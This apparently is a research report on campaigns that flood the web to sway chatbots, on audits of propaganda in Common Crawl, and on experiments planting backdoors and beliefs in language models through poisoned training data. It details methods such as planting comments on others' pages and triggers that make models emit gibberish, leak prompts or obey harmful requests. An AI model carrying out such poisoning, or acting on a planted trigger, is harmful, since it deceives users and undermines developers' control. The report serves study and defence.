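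Evidence that websites share an owner can also appear outside their text. He and Govindan found 18 machine-written sites that shared one advertising account and held more than 290,000 posts. Each site credited all its posts to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another group of 32 sites ran on the same distinctive code. Investigators can use these traces to link sites, but text extraction removes them before training.

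### Sites that want money and campaigns that want influence

Most machine-written sites are commercial. In He and Govindan's Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of them had a clear financial incentive, compared with 59.9% of other sites. Many belong to plumbers, clinics and other businesses that use a model to write their pages. The machine-written sites were also less likely to seek subscribers or donations (3.1% against 8.6%), so their owners seem to earn their money from single visits.

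An advertising farm needs people to see its ads, and its owner has reason to stop when the ads bring in less than the pages cost. Someone who wants to influence a language model needs no human visitors and can run at a loss for as long as a sponsor pays. NewsGuard attributes 358 of the 3,006 farms it has identified, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers. Farms without ads can also be commercial. The 32 sites with shared code carried no ads but linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to raise search rankings.

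Content farms run for profit can carry political claims because such claims attract clicks. One farm, CitizenWatchReport, falsely reported that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. According to NewsGuard, Russian state media amplified the story, which then reached large social media accounts in the United States. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a video network that used synthetic presenters and fabricated headlines to profit from interest in the war in Ukraine.

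A campaigner can therefore get extra copies for free by starting a story that farms want to repeat. The farms' pages are not LLM grooming under the definition used here, since their owners only want the ad revenue, but the effect on a model trained on them may be the same. Tracing ownership would not expose the campaign, because the sites have separate owners. Yet their copies add no more evidence than newspapers reprinting one agency's report.

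### What has not become cheap

A model can write a page, but it can't make other sites link to it. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by PageRank and found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked tier, against 11.6% in the most-linked one. The two lowest tiers accounted for 78.8% of the growth since 2021. AI text has thus accumulated mostly on sites with few inbound links, but many of these pages belong to small businesses, so the finding doesn't show that campaigns fail to earn links. Campaigns can also buy links, as SAPE's business shows, but each one adds to the expense.

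Placing pages on reputable domains is harder. Only 5.8% of .gov pages and 6.1% of .edu pages contained AI text in the same study, against 29.5% of .com pages. Pew's uncorrected rates are lower but show the same pattern, with about 1% for .gov and .edu and about 10% for .com. A campaigner can't simply register a .gov address, and He and Govindan suggest that personal and organizational sites may avoid machine-written text to protect their reputations.

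No one can generate a domain's history, but people can take over an old domain. Of the machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing, two-thirds had an archived page from before 2023. About a third of these older sites had previously been parked, barely used or inactive for years. One, CGS.org, had belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

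It also remains hard to get pages seen. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* reports Graphite's finding that most AI-generated articles do not appear in Google results or ChatGPT's answers. A 2025 study by He and Govindan found a weaker barrier at Bing. For 43.8% of 10,000 how-to queries, at least one of the top ten results came from a mostly machine-written site. Such sites had a median rank of 12, against 11 for the others. The two findings are compatible, since a search engine can leave out most machine-written pages and still rank a few highly.

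## Investigations and leaks: who publishes for machines

People who flood the web leave traces in domain records, government filings and sometimes leaked files. Investigators have used these traces to identify who runs several large groups of sites. It is harder to show that the owners write for language models, because the same pages can also serve human readers and search engines.

### How the Pravda network grew

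The Pravda network started as a local news business, years before there were chatbots to influence. In 2011 Yevgeny Shevchenko helped create Crimea News, a site that collected headlines from other outlets, and by 2014 similar sites for Russian cities shared a server with his web agency, TigerWeb. In *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), researchers from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst traced the later network to TigerWeb through the agency's logo on archived pages, shared internet addresses, and one Google advertising code used on fourteen news sites.

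According to an online résumé, Shevchenko worked for a state-owned company in Crimea in 2015 and 2016, after Russia annexed the peninsula. TigerWeb still has clients close to the Russian-backed government there. These ties make state support plausible, but they don't show who pays for the network today.

VIGINUM, the French government's agency against foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024 in its report *Portal Kombat* (2024). It found at least 193 sites, of which 147 were older sites about Russian and Ukrainian towns and 41 had opened in 2022 for Russian-speaking parts of Ukraine. Only five, all opened in June 2023, used the name Pravda ("truth") and addressed Western countries. According to VIGINUM, the network changed direction the day after Russia invaded Ukraine.

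Within weeks of being exposed, the network had expanded significantly in the European Union, according to EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024). In the autumn of 2024 the operators moved the country sites to subdomains of a single domain, news-pravda.com. A subdomain is a prefix to a domain name, such as "usa.", and the domain's owner can add more at no cost. By early 2025 DFRLab and CheckFirst had counted 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, including sites in Welsh, Basque and Catalan.

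Using one domain is odd for a campaign aimed at training data, because Common Crawl's quotas favor separate domains. It also lets a developer or a search engine block most of the network with a single rule. However, it pools the sites' inbound links, which helps in search rankings and could raise that domain's crawl quota.

### Millions of copies

The best-known figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles in 2024, which Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) repeats from a NewsGuard report. The American Sunlight Project had given 3.6 million as a yearly rate, which looks like an extrapolation from a two-day count. According to Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT*, the project put the output at 20,000 or more articles in 48 hours, a pace that gives 3.65 million a year.

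A direct count suggests that the network published fewer than the American Sunlight Project's 3.6 million articles in 2024. CheckFirst built a dataset by copying the requests that the sites' software uses to fetch articles from their database. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, published in April 2025, puts the dataset's total at 3.7 million articles, with country sites going back to the summer of 2023. If 3.6 million of those appeared in 2024, only about 100,000 appeared in all the other months. The American Sunlight Project may have included sites that the dataset leaves out, but 3.6 million is safer as an annual rate for early 2025 than as a count for 2024.

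By November 2025 the network had published more than 6 million articles on roughly 90 sites and was adding one every few seconds, according to *Link by link* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). If that count covers the same sites as the April one, the network added about 2.3 million articles in seven months, or nearly 11,000 a day. But ISD dates the network from 2014, so its total may include older sites, and the daily rate would then be lower.

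Hardly any of this is original. The news organizations the articles cite most are TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT, which together account for about 437,000 articles, or 12% of the total. Much of the rest comes from pro-Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram. One French-language channel, said to belong to a Russian soldier, is cited in 53,600 articles, almost as many as RT.

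Someone who compares the network's French, Polish and Serbian sites may therefore be comparing translations of one Telegram post. As in a Sybil attack, one source appears to be several independent ones, and the usual test for near-copies doesn't detect translations or paraphrases.

Few people read the sites. The Pravda sites that VIGINUM examined averaged 31,000 visits each in November 2023, and The Decoder reported that a later site about Donald Trump had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. If all 90 sites had 1,000 visitors a day, the network would have about eight visitors for each new article.

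### Links from Wikipedia and newspapers

The network has done better at getting other sites to link to it. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* reported more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. The Russian edition had 922 and the Ukrainian one 580, so the other 42 had about 400 between them. Most of the links led to crimea-news.com, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025).

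TigerWeb launched that site in 2013 as a source of local news. A Wikipedia editor who needed a reference for an event in Crimea could easily have cited it in good faith, and a link doesn't show who added it or why. The links are therefore better evidence of the network's reach than of a plan to feed language models through Wikipedia. They could still help the network reach those models, because they lead crawlers to its pages and raise its standing in the link graph.

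ISD found 919 outside sites that had linked to the network between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts read one page from each of the 303 English-language sites. Writers treated the Pravda article as a credible source on 81% of those pages and explained that it belonged to a Russia-aligned operation on only 3%. Thirty-four of the sites that cited Pravda articles as reliable, including The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes, had more than a million visits a month.

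In SybilGuard's terms, these links are attack edges, each gained by misleading an honest writer. Even hostile links can help the page they point to, because harmonic centrality is calculated from links alone and ignores the text around them. NewsGuard, for example, linked to a Pravda article in order to expose it. ISD warns that search engines also treat links as a sign of trust. Writers can avoid this by naming the page they want to debunk without linking to it.

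### Machines or readers

Because the sites serve people so poorly, the American Sunlight Project inferred that they were meant for machines. According to Meduza's summary, NewsGuard went further in March 2025 and concluded that the network's main goal was to change chatbots' output.

Low readership supports this conclusion only if the operators would have stopped had they wanted human readers. An ordinary publisher would give up on an article with eight visitors, but copying and translating an article costs so little that these operators might continue for even a small human audience, particularly if someone else pays.

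Much of what the operators do also makes sense as an attempt to win search traffic. VIGINUM described their search optimization a year before the term LLM grooming existed. The pages carry tags that point search engines to the same article in other languages, and advertising code on the older sites suggests that those sites once earned money from visitors.

Another purpose is to get banned media past European sanctions. Kateryna Aksyonova, writing for the Ukrainian watchdog Detector Media, compares the sites to proxy servers that deliver blocked propaganda under a different name. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that in February 2026 more than twenty of the sites carried an unsupported story about a call between Ukraine's president and Belgium's prime minister. The German site appears to be meant for people as well as crawlers, since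 Aksyonova notes that it asks readers to subscribe to a channel on Max, a Russian messaging app.

The timing of new sites also points to human readers or search. The operators opened several before the 2024 European elections and one for the United States on 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election. A page published that late could not reach voters through a model's training, which takes months. Voters could have found it in time through a chatbot with web search or through Google.

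The operators may also want to impress whoever funds them with millions of articles in dozens of languages. Some of the growth may have no particular aim. Once software can translate articles for one country, adding another takes little effort, so a site in Welsh is weak evidence that the operators are targeting Wales.

The history is consistent with a network that Shevchenko built for readers and search engines and that kept growing because expansion cost little. The operators may since have come to value its effect on chatbots, perhaps after the press said it had one. But their known conduct can be explained without that motive, and some of it, such as the move to a single domain, fits badly with an attempt to fill training corpora.

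The plainest statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who moved to Russia and produces propaganda there. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, according to NewsGuard, he told the audience that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. Baltic Sentinel mentions his remarks in its article on the Pravda network, but Dougan is associated with a different operation, which Recorded Future (2025) calls CopyCop and others call Storm-1516.

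Recorded Future, a security company, counted more than 300 CopyCop sites created in 2025. The sites pose as local news outlets, political parties and fact-checkers, and their operators have started using open-source language models. Dougan's remarks show that an experienced propagandist wanted to influence chatbots. They are much weaker evidence about Shevchenko's aims, and propagandists like Dougan benefit from sounding effective.

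### The Social Design Agency's plans

Internal documents are better evidence of purpose than a website's appearance, and journalists have obtained some from another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency (SDA). The Moscow company is under US, UK and EU sanctions for its part in Kremlin-directed disinformation. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, reported for Bloomberg on 73 leaked files dating from May 2023 to April 2026, including proposals, chats and screenshots.

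The agency's planners proposed Project 2026, a network of imitation encyclopedias, news outlets and invented think tanks that would capture search traffic and influence chatbots. A planning document for Germany, dated 15 January, includes the claim that 200,000 web pages had been created. Each month, staff were to edit 100 articles for search engines and use edited articles to "train" six AI platforms.

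Only a developer can train ChatGPT or Gemini, so the planners can't have meant training in the technical sense. They may have meant getting the articles into the platforms' search results, or pasting them into conversations in the hope that the models would learn from users. Pasting them was probably wasted effort, unless a developer selected those conversations for training.

The numbers also suggest something other than plain flooding. At 100 articles a month, editing all 200,000 pages would take 167 years, so most of the pages were presumably filler. The agency's proposal for Armenia shows how this might work. Staff would copy Wikipedia, watch which pages drew the most readers, and insert their own claims into those, including invented crimes by a leading politician. Nearly every page would remain accurate, so a reader or filter that sampled the site at random would probably find nothing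 wrong.

When a copied Wikipedia page differs from the original by only one paragraph, deduplication may remove it from the training data as a near-copy, though it may instead remove the original and keep the copy. To reach a model through retrieval, the copy would have to outrank Wikipedia. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that such copies seldom last because their owners can't keep them up to date.

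Most of the files carry no SDA logo, but European officials and researchers judged them genuine from their content and style. Baker and Bengani also checked what they could against independent records and found much less than the planners had described.

| Project | Plan or claim in the SDA files | What Baker and Bengani found |
|---|---|---|
| German reference site | 200,000 pages created; 100 articles edited and six AI platforms "trained" each month | The files don't identify the sites |
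| Armenian encyclopedia | Copy of Wikipedia, hosted in Turkey, with 5,000 daily visitors within three months | Three sites with pages copied from Wikipedia, opened in January 2026; their provider suspended them on 9 June |
| Existing websites | 42 sites visible in screenshots of the agency's publishing software | All 42 had existed, almost all at one Russian internet address that also appears in the files |
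| Invented think tanks | Several, to publish Kremlin-friendly analysis | One site, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", that rewrites articles from established journals |

The sites match the Armenian plan well but not completely. One of the three used a host with an office in Turkey, as the planners had wanted. But the date in the proposal's file metadata is 14 April, three months after the sites were registered. Either the proposal described work already under way, or the sites belonged to an earlier project. A group that works with the SDA, according to one of the agency's brochures, also credited images on its own news sites to one of the copies, although the images were available elsewhere. If the credits were links, they would have helped the copy in search rankings.

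The claim of 200,000 pages deserves more doubt because the SDA reports to officials who decide on its funding, and it has a record of promoting itself. Laine and Morozova (2024) described an earlier leak that included a promotional video in the style of a film trailer. In it, the agency's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, wears a hoodie with the words "Russian Ideological Troops", and the agency boasts in on-screen text of 300 media outlets and 20 think tanks. The same incentive could lead a contractor to add chatbots to its targets because officials have been reading about them.

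Even so, the files are stronger evidence of intent than anything known about the Pravda network, because people who work for the Kremlin wrote in them that influencing chatbots was a goal and set monthly targets for it.

### Israel's declared campaign

An American company has publicly stated the same kind of goal. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires anyone who does political work in the United States for a foreign government to file the contract with the Justice Department. In September 2025 Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered a $6 million contract to work for Israel through the advertising group Havas. Responsible Statecraft reported that the firm was to deploy "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

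That clause was a small part of the job. Shaw (2025) reported in *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* that the firm also had to make at least 100 videos, graphics and other pieces a month, with 5,000 variants, and buy 50 million views of its advertisements. Four-fifths of the content was for young people on platforms such as TikTok and Instagram. Poulson reported in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* that the contract rose to $9 million in December.

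Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how Parscale's firm carried out the clause. Market Brew, a search-modelling company the firm invests in, created nine websites with content designed for AI platforms. Its staff then built an imitation AI platform to test whether it drew on the sites. Among other things, they found that a platform was most likely to pick up well-sourced information.

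By the time the Washington Examiner published *Israel funds front websites*, there were at least 11 sites, each with its own name and subject, from trade to fact-checking. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was using them to influence search results and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. He defended this as putting accurate information into systems that shape public understanding, and pointed out that he had disclosed it all.

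Each site carries a statement that Clock Tower X distributes it on behalf of the State of Israel, so a careful human reader can see that the 11 identities have one owner. Poulson found the statement in the footers, which text extraction usually discards, so the sites may still look independent in a language model's training corpus.

Clock Tower X (2026) disclosed a much larger budget of $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in all, in a June filing. The invoice lists every payment as digital advertising, and the filing doesn't include the earlier clause about GPT. The total therefore can't be used to measure what Israel spends on influencing chatbots, and producing machine-written text would take very little of it.

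A second Israeli-funded project appeared in August 2026. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like a think tank, but the advertising firm Piro Inc. runs it, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. It published at least 100 articles in just over a week, none with a named author, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*. Many of the titles are questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as whether Israel is deliberately starving people in Gaza. Both outlets inferred from the form of the articles that they were meant to influence chatbots. That is weaker evidence than Parscale's contract and his own confirmation, though it is hard to explain the question titles as an attempt to build a loyal readership.

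Both projects published far less than the Pravda network. With hundreds of pages, they have little chance of outweighing other text about Israel in a training corpus. They are closer to generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing pages so that AI search systems cite them or repeat their message.

### Glassbridge, and people who write for models openly

Glassbridge is Google's name for four companies that run hundreds of sites posing as independent news outlets in dozens of countries. The sites carry material in line with the Chinese government's interests. Between 2022 and November 2024, when Google described the group, it blocked more than a thousand of these sites from its news services. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) discusses Glassbridge because its pages, like Pravda's, are in Common Crawl. Their presence there does not alone show that the companies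 intended to influence language models. The companies distribute content for paying clients, and they can profit from the number of sites they offer whether or not a language model learns from them.

Some individuals also write for models under their own names. The economist Tyler Cowen and the essayist Gwern Branwen have both said publicly that they write partly for AI readers. Like the groomers, they want future models to absorb their views, but they invent no other sources, so neither is mounting a Sybil attack.

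### What the operators count

The people behind these campaigns mostly measure their own output and the human attention it gets. The SDA's analysts credited one false story, about Ukraine's president buying his mother apartments in Dubai, with 86 million views, 10 million of them from 19 of the agency's own contractors. The German plan sets a target for the number of AI platforms "trained" but none for what those platforms should answer afterwards. Under its first contract, Clock Tower X was to be judged partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reached.

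Market Brew came closer to measuring an effect on machines, but it tested an imitation of the real systems, built by its own staff. Reporters at the Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the 11 sites. That doesn't settle whether the sites had an effect either, because a chatbot can learn a claim without citing its source, and other questions might have led it to cite the sites.

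Outside tests of the Pravda network's effect on chatbots have produced very different results. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time, while ISD found that they rarely cite it. Files from the operators could not resolve this disagreement, because the relevant evidence is in the developers' training data and the models' answers.

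## Audits of training corpora: does the material get in?

Outsiders can't search the training data behind ChatGPT or Gemini, but they can search Common Crawl, a web archive. Burns noted in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (2026) that filtered text from the archive supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT. A model trained only on the archive can't learn from a campaign's pages if the archive doesn't contain them.

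### Pravda pages in the archive

For its April 2026 audit, DFRLab searched the archive for English-language pages from the Pravda network's main domain, news-pravda.com. The entire archive held 37 of them in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab does not give these pages' share of the archive, but it is tiny. If all 40,000 had been in one crawl the size of June 2026's, they would have made up about one page in 50,000. But they accumulated over about a dozen monthly crawls, so the share is nearer one in 600,000. The thousandfold growth is also less dramatic than it looks, because the operators moved to news-pravda.com only in the autumn of 2024. A search of that domain would find few earlier pages even if Common Crawl had collected the same articles at their old addresses.

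DFRLab nevertheless predicts that this material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The count alone can't support that prediction. If influence depends on the material's share of all pages about the same claims, the number of honest pages matters too, and DFRLab did not count those.

A broader search found far more. *The Digital Poisoners*, by Brandizzi, combined lists from DFRLab and Recorded Future into a list of 306 domains and searched for them in 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024. It found 3,783 matching documents for 2013, 879,992 for 2020 and 1,966,501 for 2024.

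Most of the 2020 documents can't have come from the network's country sites, which DFRLab says date only from the summer of 2023. The network's older local sites existed in 2020, but they were presumably in Russian, which is not among the five main languages Brandizzi lists. Ukrainian and Slovak together make up 68% of his documents. Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, so his list may have included ordinary journalism.

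Brandizzi warns in a footnote that only about 2.68% of the documents were "hardcore propaganda", which he identified by comparing the documents with phrases such as "liberation of Donbas". If that rate held in 2024, about 53,000 of that year's documents would be hardcore propaganda. English documents would add to this number, but he lacked the computing power to analyse them.

### Links and the crawl quota

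DFRLab says the crawler took so many Pravda pages because the domain had probably become more valuable to it and because the site publishes a sitemap. The effect of both depends on links to the domain. Nagel's (2023) lecture slides, *Common Crawl*, give the per-domain limits for 2022. The best-linked domains could contribute up to 35 million addresses to a crawl. New domains and those ranked below 64 million could contribute only 1,000, from at most six subdomains. Limits for domains in between were set on a logarithmic scale. The crawler always sampled the sitemaps of top-ranking domains but only sometimes sampled those of lower-ranking ones. In the 2024 thread that Allison started, Nagel wrote that the approach was still the same apart from minor changes in weights and thresholds.

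Under those limits, a dozen crawls could have taken at most 12,000 pages from a domain in the lowest group. They took more than three times that many English pages alone from news-pravda.com. The domain had apparently moved to a higher group, presumably helped by the outside links that ISD counted. If it had stayed in the lowest group, the crawler would have ignored all but six of its 140 subdomains.

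Sites with few inbound links thus have a lower page quota, but most never reach it. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, compared the pages that Common Crawl knew about on 5.7 million hosts (a host is a domain or subdomain) with those it fetched in early 2024. On most hosts, it had fetched nearly all the pages it knew about. A port site with 50 pages would therefore lose few of them by having few links, while one with 50,000 would lose almost all of them, so the quota mainly limits floods on a single domain.

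It works less well against floods on many domains. In October 2017, according to Nagel's slides, the crawler collected 56 million pages from a cluster of link spam on 70,000 domains, about 800 pages from each. That was 1.5% of the crawl, a far larger share than DFRLab's 40,000 pages. At $15 a name, the domains alone would cost about $1 million. Common Crawl responded by limiting subdomains and by looking for low-ranking domains with suspiciously many subdomains or outgoing links. The most extreme domain in Nagel's example had nearly a million subdomains, so a domain with 140 would hardly stand out.

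A new domain may not stay in the archive from month to month. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) fitted a statistical model to 51 crawls. They estimated that about 40% of the domains in the crawler's pool form a stable core that it fetches every time, while the rest appear in only some crawls. If a campaign keeps opening new domains, those domains would presumably start outside that core.

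The crawler also does little to favor well-written pages. Ostendorff found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how fully Common Crawl covers a host and the share of that host's pages that pass a quality filter. Assuming that unfetched pages resemble the fetched pages from the same hosts, he estimates that the early-2024 crawl left out 58 million known pages that would have passed. Many belong to national and regional news publishers and scholarly archives. Common Crawl acknowledges that its crawls tend to underrepresent highly ranked domains, because the crawler obeys site owners' rules and tries not to overload their servers.

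### From the archive to a training corpus

Common Crawl can archive a page without its text. When DFRLab checked several archived Glassbridge pages, it found that the articles were missing. These sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. A developer whose own crawler runs JavaScript could still collect the articles.

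Pages that contain text must still pass the filters. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* kept about one document in eighty. At that average rate, about 500 of 40,000 Pravda pages would remain, though the true number could be very different.

Finding out whether the material gets in requires searching a filtered corpus. Brandizzi looked for his 306 domains in Nemotron, a dataset NVIDIA filtered for quality. He found 21,998 documents in its high-quality part, or 30 per million, and 6,920 in its low-quality part, or 2 per million. He suggests that filters may not reliably remove subtle propaganda. But if his list includes real newspapers, the higher rate in the high-quality part may instead come from the filter scoring professional journalism highly.

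There is better evidence that blocking known sites isn't enough. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report finding anti-Ukrainian propaganda in their web data even after blocking known propaganda domains. State media have a larger presence than DFRLab's count suggests the Pravda network has. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) put state media at 0.19% of English pages in FineWeb, another filtered corpus, in 2025.

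DFRLab also tested whether a model had learned any of this text. It gave the opening of a document to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training, and checked whether the model reproduced the rest. The model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab had to use other material.

| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model did |
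|---|---|---|
| RT article on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Reproduced it almost word for word |
| RRN, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Did not reproduce it |
| Glassbridge news pages | Pages without article text | Did not reproduce them |
| Chinese state television's press release about an Iraq War documentary | Readable text on Glassbridge sites | Reproduced it almost word for word |

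The two successes are strong evidence that the model's training data included both texts, but the texts may not have come from the copies DFRLab found. The press release also appeared on PR Newswire, whose releases many sites reprint, and other sites may have copied the RT article.

The failures are just as hard to interpret, because a model can usually reproduce a text only after training on many copies of it. RRN's pages were presumably mostly different articles with few copies of each. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them and learned some of their claims without memorizing the wording.

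### Planting text on other people's pages

A campaigner can avoid the quota for new domains by adding text to sites that Common Crawl already visits. Graf and colleagues used a method they call HalfLife to estimate an inclusion rate of about 0.13% for such text. They sampled 181,857 pages from the December 2025 crawl and replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The table divides the filtering into its three steps.

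| Stage | Share that passes | Left from a million sampled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

To get n documents into the corpus, an attacker has to try about n/p pages, where p is the inclusion rate. Getting in 250 documents, the number in the well-known backdoor experiment, would take

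250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts.

Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider the larger number feasible with automated commenting.

That may overstate the attacker's chances. The 3.4% are pages where the team detected comments, and many don't accept comments from strangers. In a separate tally of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23%, had a form that worked without an account. If the same proportion applied to the main sample, the inclusion rate would fall to 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000, unless the attacker created accounts. The simulation also leaves out moderators and spam filters. The sample consists of pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and a new comment can enter the archive only if the crawler returns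 to the page after someone posts it.

Other results favor the attacker. Document-level deduplication made no difference to survival, presumably because each planted comment sat on a different page. A network that copies whole articles lacks this advantage. A short comment also barely changes a page's quality score. One page passed the filters with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The small effect on page scores may explain why survival did not rise significantly when the team had a language model repeatedly rewrite the comments to get past the filters.

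Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the Olmo 3 data. But an attacker would reach 0.13% only by planting text on every page with comments, or about 71 million pages in a crawl the size of June 2026's.

Advertisements failed as a route into training data. The team examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. As on the Glassbridge sites, scripts load the content, so 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts, about three-quarters of the slots filled with frames whose content the surrounding page can't read. A few slots contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser.

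The comment estimate is based on simulation and one open pipeline. The team posted comments only on its own test sites to avoid harming real ones. Another company's filters could let through far more or far less.

### Corpora that outsiders can't search

Commercial developers may use their own crawlers and filters, so counts from Common Crawl don't necessarily show how much of the material is in the training data for ChatGPT or Gemini. DFRLab expects the risk to be greatest for smaller developers and those who release open models, because they depend more on public crawls and are less likely to filter them rigorously.

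The companies could check their own data with little computing. Brandizzi's search of 29.1 billion documents took 1,482 processor hours, or about a day on a server with 64 processor cores. A developer could run the same kind of search on its filtered corpus and publish the number of documents from known propaganda domains without releasing the corpus.

To measure how planted documents affected a model, researchers have to train one model with them and another without them, then compare the models' answers. Even an exact count of the documents in the training corpus would not show that effect.

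## Training experiments: how much planted text changes a model

Comparing doses of planted text is expensive because each dose requires another round of training, so researchers have mostly used small models, with between 65 million and 13 billion parameters. When they measure a dose, they count only text that is already in the corpus.

Training experiments have produced very different results, and most of the difference probably comes from what each team planted. One team used 250 documents to plant a behaviour set off by a secret trigger. Another used the equivalent of a million short texts to plant an opinion about well-known companies, and could hardly measure the effect after post-training.

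### A trigger planted with 250 documents

Early experiments measured planted text as a share of the training corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. Three of the four attacks were backdoors, each meant to make the model respond to a trigger phrase in one of three ways: by producing gibberish, repeating the private text in its prompt, or complying with a harmful request. The fourth was belief manipulation.

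The team then put the models through instruction tuning and a second stage that trained them to favour the better of two answers. It called an effect persistent if the model still differed measurably from a clean one after both stages. By that standard, every attack persisted except the one meant to produce harmful answers. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, and some models produced gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger.

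Zhang and colleagues also reduced the amount of planted text in the gibberish attack in tenfold steps. The attack clearly persisted at 0.001% of tokens (a million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000). Because every model's corpus was the same size, the experiment couldn't show whether the effect depended on the share of planted tokens or their number.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of planted documents from that of their share of the corpus by giving larger models more text. They trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including some of every size, got about 20 tokens per parameter. The rest, all from the two smaller sizes, got half or double that. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each corpus,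 each of which began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the one for the largest. The effect stayed about the same even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20. The attack therefore needed between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. This is consistent with the range of 100,000 to a million in the earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, although the two teams used different documents and measures.

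The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They started from a version halfway through its original training and varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on the number of planted samples the model had seen. The samples were somewhat less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of texts used for a single update of the model. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on planted text. If so, a campaign would be more effective with its pages scattered through the corpus.

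### Competing text

The 250-document result does not carry over to the port story, because the trigger phrase never appears in honest text. The extra text that a larger model trains on therefore never contradicts the planted continuation. Souly and colleagues found that the German backdoor was also precise, since the model mostly kept writing in English when given phrases that looked similar to the trigger. The planted samples had changed its predictions in a small set of contexts that almost never occur in ordinary text.

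When planted text makes a claim about a known subject, honest text also influences what the model predicts in the same contexts. Each honest article about who owns the port makes the model more likely to name the government. A corpus twenty times as large should contain about twenty times as many of these articles, but it would still contain no honest text that uses a secret trigger.

In a fine-tuning experiment, the researchers further trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an existing Meta chatbot model, on a small set of examples to make it obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of planted examples needed seems to have barely changed when the amount of other data grew a hundredfold. According to the curve they fitted to the results, an attack that works 80% of the time takes about 30 planted examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000.

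However, the researchers added only harmless questions with ordinary answers. The examples that most directly opposed the planted behaviour showed the model refusing harmful requests without the trigger, and the researchers always included equal numbers of these and the planted examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated text dilutes an attack very little, but it didn't test the effect of increasing the opposing text relative to the planted text.

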